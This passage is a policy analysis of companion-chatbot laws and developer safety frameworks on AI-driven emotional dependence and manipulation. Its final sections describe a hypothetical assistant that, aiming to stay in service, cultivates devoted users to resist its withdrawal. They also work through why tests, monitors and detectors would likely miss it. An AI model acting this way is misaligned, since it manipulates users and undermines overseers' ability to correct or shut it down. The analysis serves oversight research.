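If SB 243 covers the assistant, its operator must have a suicide protocol before the assistant can serve the devoted user. But nothing he says calls for a crisis referral, so he will not be counted in the annual report. The law requires a notice that the assistant is AI only if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. An openly artificial assistant need not show the notice, which would only tell him what he already knows. He may see the warning that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. His devotion triggers no duty under SB 243, and without a violation he could not sue, even if he lost his job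 because of that devotion.

If the operator later retired the persona and he said he no longer wanted to live, the law's protocol would require a referral to a crisis service. That referral could be vital, but it would respond to his despair, after months in which his attachment had triggered no safeguard. The Assembly analysis describes a similar case in Belgium, where a man sought comfort from a chatbot, grew dependent on it and eventually offered to sacrifice himself if it would save the planet.

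The July version of SB 243 would have helped somewhat more. If the persona urged him to talk longer or come back sooner, the operator might have violated the engagement clause, and an auditor might have noticed. But a persona that didn't push for more than 15 minutes a night and asked him to save a copy of its files would have encouraged loyalty rather than use.

Adam's Law would protect him only if the operator chose not to determine users' ages. The operator would then have to keep the time limits and memory restrictions for everyone it did not actually know to be an adult, and few makers of general assistants would accept that. Even then, only children and their parents could sue under the law.

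If the user were 15, the operator would have to take reasonable measures against much of what might have made him devoted. The rules apply to the chatbot's behavior, so they would work equally well whether its persona was trained for revenue or had an aim of its own. But none of the 14 prohibitions covers asking a child to campaign for the chatbot or preserve a copy of it. The closest one covers requests for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going.

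## Laws that address emotional dependence directly

California's SB 243 mainly requires notices and a suicide protocol. Other legislatures have regulated the user's relationship with the AI, and their rules differ in what a regulator must prove. Intent-based rules apply when someone meant to manipulate users, while effect-based rules apply when a practice influences or harms users in a specified way, or is likely to, regardless of intent.

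Suppose a companion chatbot answers a goodbye by saying it will be sad alone. A regulator enforcing an intent-based rule would need evidence of a purpose, such as a memo setting a target for longer sessions. Such a memo may not exist if the behaviour emerged from training. An effect-based rule would require evidence of what these messages do to users, and dependence can take months to appear. Legislators can avoid both problems by prohibiting the message itself, as New York has done for minors.

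A rule about the developer's intentions would not cover an AI system that cultivates followers for an aim of its own if the developer never intended it to do so.

### New York's two laws

New York's first law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. According to Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards For AI Companions Are Now In Effect*, it covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up conversations about personal matters. Operators must tell every user that they are talking to AI, both at the start and at least every three hours. They must also refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from operators that don't comply. The law protects adults as well as children, but it doesn't limit what a chatbot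 can do to make users attached.

On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law, S9051B, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), covers generative AI systems that converse in natural language and give ongoing, adaptive responses. This includes general assistants as well as companion apps. Customer service, research and technical tools are exempt only if they cannot respond on other subjects. Businesses' internal systems have a separate exemption.

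The law defines 12 kinds of unsafe feature. Those most relevant to attachment are features with which a chatbot would:

- suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel human emotions;
- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them;
- present something as its personal opinion, or make an emotional appeal;
- flatter the user or behave sycophantically;
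- bring up the user's emotions beyond a direct response to what the user wrote;
- use health or personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session;
- encourage the user to keep secrets, withdraw from others or avoid seeking help.

The rest concern self-harm and drugs, sexual content, deception about the chatbot's lack of sentience, engagement that overrides safety guardrails, and any similar feature the attorney general adds by regulation. The engagement item is narrower than the clause California dropped from SB 243, because it doesn't apply to a chatbot that prolongs conversations without overriding a guardrail.

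New York's 2025 law included unprompted emotional questions in its definition of a companion chatbot, and its 2026 law prohibits chatbots from asking minors such questions. The state has gone from warning children about companion chatbots to prohibiting much of what makes a chatbot a companion. The attorney general doesn't have to prove intent or harm, so if a chatbot tells a 14-year-old that it missed him, it doesn't matter whether the company scripted the line or the model learned it in training.

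The law also affects some adults. An operator may provide these features only after using an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor, and a user's own claim to be an adult is not enough. Adults who refuse an age check would therefore get the version meant for children. S9051B does not protect adults once the operator has verified their age.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. The text creates no right for families to sue.

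### Manipulative engagement in other states

By 1 September 2026, 12 states had passed companion chatbot laws. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, report that all but New York's and Rhode Island's had special protections for minors, which generally included reasonable measures against manipulative engagement and emotional dependency. California's SB 243 was one of these ten laws, but Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) points out that it lacked the stronger bans on manipulative engagement found in Washington and Oregon. New York and California have both since passed stricter laws.

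Washington's law, which takes effect in 2027, addresses emotional dependence directly. The Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225*, an earlier version of the bill, required reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that lead a chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship" with the user. Mayer Brown (2026) quotes the same wording from the version that passed. The rule depends on a technique's effect, but that effect is starting or prolonging an emotional relationship, so this wording does not require proof that the relationship was harmful. Much depends on how "manipulative" is interpreted, because a kind reply can also prolong a relationship.

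The ban applies only if the operator knows the user is a minor or if the chatbot is directed at minors. The Nexus of Privacy's *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments* urged extending it to everyone because many adults are vulnerable too, but legislators did not do so. The suicide protocol does cover adults, and they get a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is AI. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* notes that the law excludes general virtual assistants, so it may not protect a teenager who uses one as a companion.

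Tobey and colleagues explain that Connecticut's law instead forbids offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of specified harmful interactions. An operator cannot defend itself by showing that it meant well, or perhaps even that it took reasonable precautions. This standard is hard to meet with a general-purpose model because users can steer it into many roles.

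Congress has passed no comparable law, although its members have introduced several bills. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the CHAT Act* describes a September 2025 bill that mainly aims to protect minors from sexual content and other harmful behaviour by AI companions. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) would require child safety by design, parental settings and independent audits. In March, the Office of Rep. Guthrie (2026) summarised a broader House package that would require annual audits of online platforms and let the Federal Trade Commission fine violators.

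None of these bills appears to have become law. At the end of October, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, described Congress as doing little to regulate AI and said President Trump had warned states not to. It also said that eight states sued OpenAI that month under general consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. Consumer protection laws may offer adults a remedy that most companion laws do not.

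### China's duty to respond to dependence

China's rules on human-like AI interaction, which five government agencies published in April 2026, took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists work assistants, customer service and educational tools among the exclusions. These exclusions apply to services without ongoing emotional interaction, so it would be hard to decide whether the rules cover a work assistant that becomes someone's confidant.

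The Chinese rules protect adults from manipulation, unlike Washington's ban. Providers may not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependency or addiction, or damage users' real relationships. They also may not use emotional manipulation to induce unreasonable decisions that harm users' interests. These prohibitions mainly concern a service's effects, but another bars providers from designing a service to replace real social interaction or control users' psychology, which seems to concern the provider's purpose.

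When a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display pop-up reminders that the content comes from AI. It must also remind the user how long they have been talking after every two consecutive hours. The first duty implies that providers have to look for signs of dependence, but Latham & Watkins give no threshold or method for recognising them. The reminders are also a weak response, because a woman who celebrates an anniversary with her AI partner is unlikely to change her mind after seeing a pop-up about his being artificial.

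The rules for emergencies are stronger. If a provider detects suicidal intent, another threat to life, or a risk of major property loss, it must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual family members, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services.

A service must stop promptly when the user asks to exit, and may not prolong the interaction to keep them there. This rule would be the easiest to enforce because a Chinese regulator could test compliance without deciding whether anyone was dependent. The regulator could repeat De Freitas and colleagues' audit by sending each companion app 200 goodbye messages.

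Providers must submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how long people use the service and how the provider identifies users in extreme situations. Fines are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation endangers life and health and has harmful consequences. That is a small amount for a large company, so the authorities' power to suspend a service is probably the greater deterrent.

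In July 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents as the rules were about to take effect. Removing a feature is simpler than monitoring all its users for dependence, but it takes a companion away from users who were coping well. Providers must give notice before they end an entire service, but the summary mentions no such duty for removing a single persona, which may hurt a user just as much.

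### Europe's existing ban and its proposed law

The European Union has no law specifically about AI companions, as Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, point out. The closest existing rule is Article 5 of the AI Act, which prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

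A regulator can rely on either a technique's objective or its effect. Because the Act uses the word "purposefully", a provider could still argue that a behavior its model acquired in training was not a purposeful technique, although the Act's preamble explains that the provider need not have intended the harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability.

Article 5 protects adults, but it fits emotional dependence poorly. If a man talks to a companion every night and is content, a regulator may struggle to identify a decision the companion distorted or a significant harm that followed. The farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues tested, for example, added less than two minutes to a conversation. A persona that persuaded a user to empty his savings account would be a much clearer violation. Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, also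 considers existing EU rules insufficient for companions and proposes additions to the planned Digital Fairness Act.

On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would not require proof of significant harm. Under Article 14, AI companions and general chatbots accessible to minors would have to avoid simulating interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Zarkos (2026), in *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act*, notes that the proposal does not prohibit human-like features or an emotional tone as such. Providers would have to test for risks to minors before launch, and all but the smallest companies would also have to monitor for harm afterwards. According to National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act*, fines could reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can still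 change the proposal.

Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, worries that Article 14 does not expressly address training, even though training can make a model seem like a friend. This gap may be smaller than it looks, because the duty covers how the system behaves. If training produced a chatbot that makes users dependent, the provider would still have to fix it.

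### The limits on memory

The KIDS Act would also, by default, stop chatbots from using information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. The exception could matter if a child mentioned suicide the night before. New York's text has no such exception. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts the Future of Privacy Forum's example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to use the earlier conversation to warn the child.

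The evidence that forgetting prevents attachment is limited. Memory made little difference in the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, though it lasted only four weeks and included no children. New York's rule could also make dependence that develops slowly harder to address. If an operator noticed over several months that a girl had stopped mentioning her friends, the operator might break the law by letting the chatbot use that in its next reply.

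### Testing for likely dependence

A provider cannot test for this by checking replies one at a time because, as Roeingh also points out, messages that look harmless individually can foster dependence over months.

Zarkos describes a 2026 study by Kim, Xie and Yang in which 284 adolescents, each taking part with a parent, compared matched chatbot replies in two styles, one relational and one more transparent about being AI. The adolescents felt closer to the relational chatbot and trusted it more. A provider could use a quick experiment like this to compare children's first reactions to early designs, but it cannot show whether anyone becomes dependent.

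A more convincing test would resemble the British trial. The provider would randomly assign volunteers to the companion as designed or to a plainer version with the same abilities, and follow them for two months. Before starting, it would publish a definition of dependence. For example, it might count participants as dependent if they have repeatedly failed to cut down and if both they and a relative report that they have withdrawn from other people. A planned week without the chatbot would show how participants cope. The trial would be safest if it began with adults, continued with older teenagers only if the results were reassuring, and stopped if participants got worse.

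Suppose 10% of people using the plain version met the definition, compared with 14% of those using the companion. The companion's design would then have made one extra person dependent for every 25 users. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the provider would need just over 1,000 people in each group, about as many in total as took part in the main British trial. OpenAI could afford this, but a small company might not be able to, and the proposal exempts small companies only from monitoring after launch.

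The result would still not settle what "likely" means. Most users in this example do not become dependent, so a provider could argue that dependence is unlikely. But if a million children used the companion, the extra four percentage points would mean 40,000 more dependent children. The Commission would do better to limit how much a design may increase dependence compared with a plainer version. A provider would then know before the trial what result would count as a failure.

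### How the rules compare

| Rule | Who it protects | Intent or effect | Who must measure | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 law | Everyone | Neither; it requires notices and a crisis protocol | Operator, for suicidal thoughts | Up to $15,000 a day |
| New York, S9051B | Minors, and adults whose age the operator has not verified | Neither; a prohibited feature is enough | Operator, but only users' ages | Up to $25,000 per violation |
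| Washington, manipulation ban | Minors | Effect on the relationship | No stated measure of dependence | Private lawsuits |
| China, human-like interaction rules | Everyone, with extra rules for minors and older people | Mostly effect, sometimes purpose | Provider, with official review | Up to 200,000 yuan, or suspension |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Everyone | Either, together with significant harm | No specific duty to measure dependence | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
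| EU KIDS Act (proposed) | Minors | Likely effect | Provider, before and usually after launch | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

Of these rules, only China's and Article 5 restrict the manipulation of adults who have proved their age. Both could apply to the devoted hospital administrator if his AI persona persuaded him to break his employer's rules and he lost his job. China also prohibits content that induces users to reveal trade secrets or personal information, which might cover a request for hospital files. Neither rule requires the developer to have planned any of this. But a regulator would probably hear about him only after he had acted, because until then he would have no reason to complain.

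### Speech, vague wording and lonely users

Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, argues that New York's wording raises First Amendment concerns. The Electronic Frontier Foundation made a similar objection to the engagement clause in California's original bill. New York's law is easier to defend in that it is designed to protect children, but it restricts more of what a chatbot can say. If a 16-year-old asked which of her two poems was better, the chatbot could explain which has the stronger images but could not frame its answer as a personal opinion. A ban on obstructing users who want to leave a conversation would restrict much less speech, and there is already experimental evidence that such tactics keep people chatting.

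Atkins (2026) reports in *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids* that business groups also call New York's law unconstitutionally vague. The law does not define flattery or sycophancy. Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum asks whether "I'm proud of you for telling me that" would be encouragement or illegal flattery. He adds that the law covers features that produce such output "at any point", so a single reply might violate it.

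The maximum penalty could depend heavily on how a court counts violations. Suppose a chatbot sent minors a million replies a day, and 1,000 of those (0.1%) flattered them. If a court treated each flattering reply as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $25 million a day. A court might instead count the feature as one violation, since the law prohibits providing features, not individual sentences.

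The attorney general can reduce this uncertainty by issuing regulations with examples. Washington's requirement of "reasonable measures" is more forgiving of a single mistake, but it is also vague. Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) argued for objective, testable requirements based on concrete product features. That is good advice for exit buttons and time limits, but it is harder to follow for flattery because a precise list of banned phrases would be easy to evade.

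In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, sponsor Alex Bores answers opponents by citing Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. His death is a strong reason to regulate how chatbots handle a suicidal child, but it less clearly justifies stopping a chatbot from asking an unhappy child how he feels.

Lonely children may have the most to gain or lose from these rules. In Kim, Xie and Yang's experiment, adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot tended to report more stress and anxiety and poorer family relationships. A warm reply might be part of the little comfort such a child gets that day, or might make the child less likely to turn to an adult. The experiment can't show which is more common. The British trial found little benefit to adults from warmer models, but the researchers had not specifically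 recruited lonely people.

The KIDS Act gives chatbots more room to comfort children than New York's law does, because a provider could keep a caring tone if its tests showed little risk of dependence. New York prohibits chatbots from asking about a child's feelings unprompted, regardless of test results. It could reasonably allow that question when the chatbot also encourages the child to talk to someone they trust.

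## Manipulation thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Companion chatbot laws protect individual users, but developers also publish safety frameworks for harm on a far larger scale, such as an attack with a biological weapon. In a framework, a developer names the dangerous capabilities it will test for, usually sets a threshold for each, and commits to extra precautions if a model crosses one. Some frameworks now cover harmful manipulation, which means influencing people's beliefs or behaviour in ways that bypass or exploit their judgment and harm them or others.

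### Google DeepMind's capability level

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model at such a level could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes precautions. The current version of the policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps the level but still labels it exploratory. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of people's interactions with it, resulting in additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI.

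Before the first public release of a new frontier model, the company tests how close the model is to each critical level. It sets an alert threshold below each level, so that a model should trigger a closer look before it becomes dangerous. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff and, if needed, outside experts assess the risk and plan a response, which may include safety training, monitoring or checks on who is using the model. If they judge that the model is still far from the critical level, the company may move the alert threshold. A model that has reached the critical level needs a safety case before general release, which is a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

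Some of the manipulation tests use human participants, a company representative told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In a study that Google DeepMind (2026) described in March, researchers recorded people's attitudes and then randomly assigned them to an explicitly steered AI, an AI with less explicit steering, or a comparison group without AI. Afterwards they measured attitudes again and looked for changes in behaviour. They were interested in both how well the manipulation works (efficacy) and how readily the model attempts it (propensity). The critical level depends on capability, although propensity is the better guide to a system with its own aims, because a persuasive model that manipulates only on request is dangerous mainly when someone misuses it.

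Google DeepMind classifies harmful manipulation as misuse, meaning that a hostile person or group uses the model to do harm. This makes its manipulation threshold poorly suited to a deliberately built following. The company requires safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model externally, so a model that won over the company's own engineers, who might be its most useful followers, would not trigger them. The company can also treat the added risk of a release as low if rivals already offer equally capable models with few safeguards. A propagandist could indeed use a rival's model instead, but people devoted to one persona aren't equally devoted to every chatbot, so a rival's product does not make their loyalty less risky.

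Another weakness is that a new version needs a further full assessment only if meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance could undermine the earlier case for its safety. An update that made a model warmer but no more capable might not trigger that assessment.

A different part of Google DeepMind's policy covers models with aims of their own. It includes a lower, "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches when the company can no longer rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. The company then periodically assesses the model's propensities and the company's defences, including for risky internal uses. But this level concerns a model's ability to get around oversight, and a persona could win admirers without that ability, in ordinary conversations that the company logs and can read.

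*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the tracked levels but calls the definition of this level vague, because it is unclear which evaluations would show that a model had reached it. Harmful manipulation has no tracked level. The commentary also criticises Google DeepMind for not specifying who can block a release or what happens when its teams disagree.

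### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as a severe risk, on a scale from low to critical, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The version of 15 April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three categories, and persuasion is not one of them. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its Model Spec, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. It also created research categories for capabilities that might cause severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. Its examples did not include persuasion.

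Fortune (2025) reported that several people commended the new version of OpenAI's framework, while others criticised the removal of persuasion as a risk category. Nine days after the new version was published, OpenAI began rolling out the flattering GPT-4o update. The old persuasion category would probably not have stopped that release. A model can flatter users excessively without being unusually good at changing their minds, so its persuasion score may not reveal the flattery.

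In May 2026 OpenAI addressed manipulation again in a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations. It covers four systemic risks: cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. These are risks of severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks, so the new document did not reverse the decision of April 2025.

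OpenAI sets three capability tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence than testing beforehand, at least against influence operations. This is reasonable because a propaganda campaign may use thousands of accounts, each posting messages that look harmless alone, and a laboratory test of the model would reveal little about such a campaign.

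The same could be true of attachment that grows over months, but monitoring detects only what it is designed to detect. OpenAI's examples of manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Its search for such operations in spring 2025 did not alert it to users in psychological distress.

OpenAI's definition of loss of control comes closer to covering the risk from a model with devoted users, because it includes being unable to shut a model down reliably. But the tiers for that risk describe what the model can do by itself, such as evading detection or acquiring resources. If opposition from thousands of users deterred OpenAI from shutting a model down, OpenAI would have partly lost control of it, even if the model had not evaded detection.

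### What the EU code of practice asks of signatories

One of the legal regimes OpenAI had in mind is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to the code's objectives, as reproduced in Zacherl's online edition, it helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The code deals with how developers manage risk, while Article 5 of the Act bans certain manipulative practices.

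For each systemic risk it identifies, a signatory must set clear, measurable thresholds for what it will accept and explain how they guide its decisions, according to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). The institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) says the signatory must base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether the risks are acceptable, and document who is responsible for them at every level of the organisation. The duty to reduce risk lasts for a model's whole life, according to the institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025).

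OpenAI's approach to manipulation is hard to reconcile with the first of these duties. The company names manipulation as a systemic risk but publishes no threshold for it. Its Frontier Governance Framework is a public summary of a fuller document, which might contain one. But OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, and it would have little reason to do so if it had a measurable threshold.

Much also depends on which measure the signatory chooses under the code. For example, a developer might decide not to release a model that shifted voters' preferences in a mock election by more than five points compared with reading a leaflet. That threshold would be clear and measurable, but a model that slowly made its users devoted could easily stay below it.

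### Anthropic's policy and risk reports

Anthropic also addresses manipulation in its compliance document but not in the thresholds of its voluntary policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for two levels of chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and for AI that automates research. Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework covers harmful manipulation and includes a tiered system for evaluating capabilities. Anthropic uses that framework to comply with regulation including SB 53, a California law that, according to Anthropic, requires frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

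The voluntary policy touches on manipulation in its section on misaligned AI. Anthropic thinks a developer should make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument may include evidence that models "lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". This is the closest any of these policies comes to addressing whether a model influences people for its own ends. However, this is one of several kinds of evidence a developer could combine, and the passage is part of a set of industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

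Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, applies the policy to actual models. Anthropic defines sabotage as a model's misuse of its access within an organisation to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions. It names eight pathways, including poisoning the training data of future models, escaping to outside computers and skewing decisions inside major governments. None is about winning the public's loyalty. In its August report, Anthropic keeps the eight pathways and argues that little risk lies outside them.

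Anthropic's work on sabotage is still relevant to models that attract devoted users. The company looks for signs that a model consistently pursues dangerous goals across many situations, and it did not believe that Claude Opus 4.6 had such goals. A model without them would have no reason to recruit people to serve them. But if Anthropic missed such a goal, an employee devoted to the model could make several of the eight sabotage pathways easier, for example by approving the model's code without reading it properly.

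### What persuasion experiments can measure

The case for taking manipulation seriously is stronger now than when OpenAI dropped the category. In a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

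The second result matters more for devotion because donors give something up. But it is a ratio, and three times a small effect may still be small. People can also donate because the cause seems good, without feeling loyal to whoever asked.

Loyalty may depend on a different skill. Suppose one chatbot moves a person's opinion by 8 points in a single conversation, while another moves it by only 0.5 points but talks to the person every day. If 2% of any accumulated change fades each day, the results look like this:

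| Day | One persuasive conversation | Daily conversations with a weak persuader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 30 | 4.5 points | 11.4 points |
| 90 | 1.3 points | 20.9 points |
| 180 | 0.2 points | 24.3 points |

A test on the first day would rate the second chatbot as sixteen times weaker. These numbers are invented, and real influence might not add up this way, because people may get bored, or notice what the chatbot is doing and resist.

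The British trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some evidence on both possibilities. The warmer models became less appealing over the month, but they affected participants' belief in AI consciousness and interest in future companionship only with repeated contact. A one-off test would therefore have overstated the models' lasting appeal and missed two of the changes most relevant to devotion.

Persuasion tests are better at showing that a model can influence people than at ruling out influence that builds slowly. They also assign the model its goal, and a model that argues very well for an assigned position may never try to win anyone over for itself. A model that debates poorly may still be very good at making lonely people feel understood.

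### Whether long-term influence should have its own threshold

The main reason to set a threshold in advance is that attachment is hard to undo. A developer can patch a flaw that lets people extract weapons advice, but it has no similar fix for a friendship that users have had with a model for a year. Supporters of GPT-4o helped keep it in ChatGPT for about six months after OpenAI first removed it. If a developer had already published the level of influence it would not accept, it would find it harder to make an exception for a popular and profitable model.

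The first practical difficulty is that many six-month trials would end after the developer had replaced the model, while shorter trials would share the weakness of one-off tests. A developer could run long trials on a few models and use the results to interpret shorter tests of their successors, but the comparison might be unreliable if a successor had a new persona or better memory.

A capability threshold might also fail to separate dangerous models from ordinary ones. The typical 2025 assistant was nearly as warm as the models that produced the most attachment in the British trial. If most assistants can make some people attached, a threshold low enough to cover a dangerous one would cover nearly all of them, including tutors and support tools that people have good reason to trust.

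Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security for models that reach its manipulation level, partly because such harm develops slowly and society can defend itself. The slow pace helps when people can see the harm coming, but it helps less when those affected are content and distrust the developer's warnings.

These objections apply mostly to a threshold for how much attachment a model *can* produce. A threshold for what a model does with that attachment would be more selective. It could limit how often the model, unprompted, asks users to act on its behalf. Many warm assistants would never do this, and nobody would have to decide how much affection is too much.

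Such requests could be too rare to find before release. If a model made one such request in every 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations would have about a 90% chance of finding none. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce 1,000 of them daily. OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release therefore makes sense here, provided the company publishes what it counts and the rate at which it will act.

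The developer would also have to decide in advance what to do. It could stop offering the model to new users while it investigates, so that fewer people become attached and no existing user loses a companion. If it waits until the only remedy is to withdraw the model, it will face opposition from the users whose loyalty caused concern.

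## Whether the safeguards would catch a system building a loyal following

None of the developers' frameworks limits how often a model asks users to act on its behalf. A system building a following would therefore face only existing safeguards, most of which serve other purposes.

A hypothetical general assistant has 1.2 billion weekly users and its own aim of staying in service. It is warm and accurate, and treats almost everyone as a good assistant would. It also looks for people who are already attached to it and could be useful, and slowly deepens the attachment of 10,000 of them.

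One user is a legislator's aide who drafts technology policy. The assistant remembers her worries, tells her when an argument is weak and encourages her to see her friends. After eight months, it says that a new bill would make it easier for regulators to withdraw AI models, and that it would be sorry to lose their conversations. She decides on her own to argue against that part of the bill.

### Training and pre-release tests

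The assistant could have learned this behaviour in training in two ways. The rewards may have favoured it, as they did when Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to single out susceptible users. Or the aim may have come from another source, such as a persona in the training data, and the rewards did not discourage it.

A developer that scores replies for sycophancy would find little wrong in either case, because the assistant criticises the aide's drafts. Screening the training data for flattery would also help little.

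The assistant would probably do well on the emotional reliance tests, which come next, since it never disparages anyone's friends or asks to be the only one a user confides in. The tests' simulated users are also unlikely to include anyone like the aide. Only one real user in 120,000 is a target, so a test with 1,000 simulated users who resembled the general public would have less than a 1% chance of including one.

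A test limited to strongly attached users would be more likely to include targets. If 0.15% of users are strongly attached, about one in 180 of those users is a target, so 1,000 simulated users with a realistic range of jobs would include five or six. Even if the assistant failed with every target, its average score would fall by only about 0.6 percentage points, and OpenAI has released models after larger declines.

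The assistant might also detect that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, warns that a model that detects a test may change its behaviour and invalidate the result. However, *SayDo* (2026), a study of robot control, found no systematic effect on outcomes.

### Single conversations and patterns across users

After release, the aide talks to the assistant for 20 minutes a night, so she would rarely see a break reminder. She says nothing that calls for a crisis referral. She has proved that she is an adult, so New York's ban on emotional appeals does not protect her. A classifier might detect her attachment if she mentions it, but not how it arose.

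Some safeguards use information from more than one conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, short factual notes that a model writes about a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In its tests of GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult cases spread over several conversations, the summaries improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

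However, OpenAI uses the summaries only for those two subjects, and is considering extending them only to biology and cyber safety. The notes also describe the user's behaviour, but in the aide's case the developer would need notes on what the assistant had been doing.

Developers also compare accounts when they investigate misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted in seven areas, including influence operations, surveillance and fraud. In each, the investigators were looking for people who used Claude to do harm, but the hypothetical assistant has no such person behind it. Its 10,000 users have separate accounts, write in their own words and mean what they say, so they would not look like a coordinated campaign.

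### Finding 10,000 people among 1.2 billion

The developer could try to build a detector for cultivated users. Suppose it flags 90% of cultivated users (its sensitivity) and leaves 99% of all other users unflagged (its specificity).

These inputs are illustrative, as are the 1.2 billion users and the 10,000 targets. The share of users who are strongly attached, 0.15% or 1.8 million people, is based on OpenAI's estimate from October 2025. All the targets are among these 1.8 million people.

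| Whom the detector checks | People checked | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attached users only | 1.8 million | 9,000 | 17,900 | 33% |
| Everyone | 1.2 billion | 9,000 | About 12 million | Under 0.1% |
| Users whom an imperfect attachment detector has flagged | 7.4 million | 7,200 | About 74,000 | 9% |

When the detector checks only attached users, it flags about 26,900 people, and a third of the flags are correct. At 20 minutes each, investigating these flags would take about 9,000 hours, or a year's work for five people. Checking everyone would produce about 12 million flags, which would take more than 2,000 people a year to investigate.

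The first row assumes that the developer knows exactly who is attached. The third row more realistically starts with a detector that finds 80% of attached users and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. If the two detectors make their mistakes independently, only about one flag in 11 is correct.

Even this is probably too optimistic, because a specificity of 99% requires cultivated users' conversations to differ visibly from those of other attached users. If they didn't, the second detector would do no better than picking attached users at random, and only one flag in 180 would be correct. The difference is most likely to be in what the assistant asks for or hints at, so developers should look there.

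### Off the platform and at retirement

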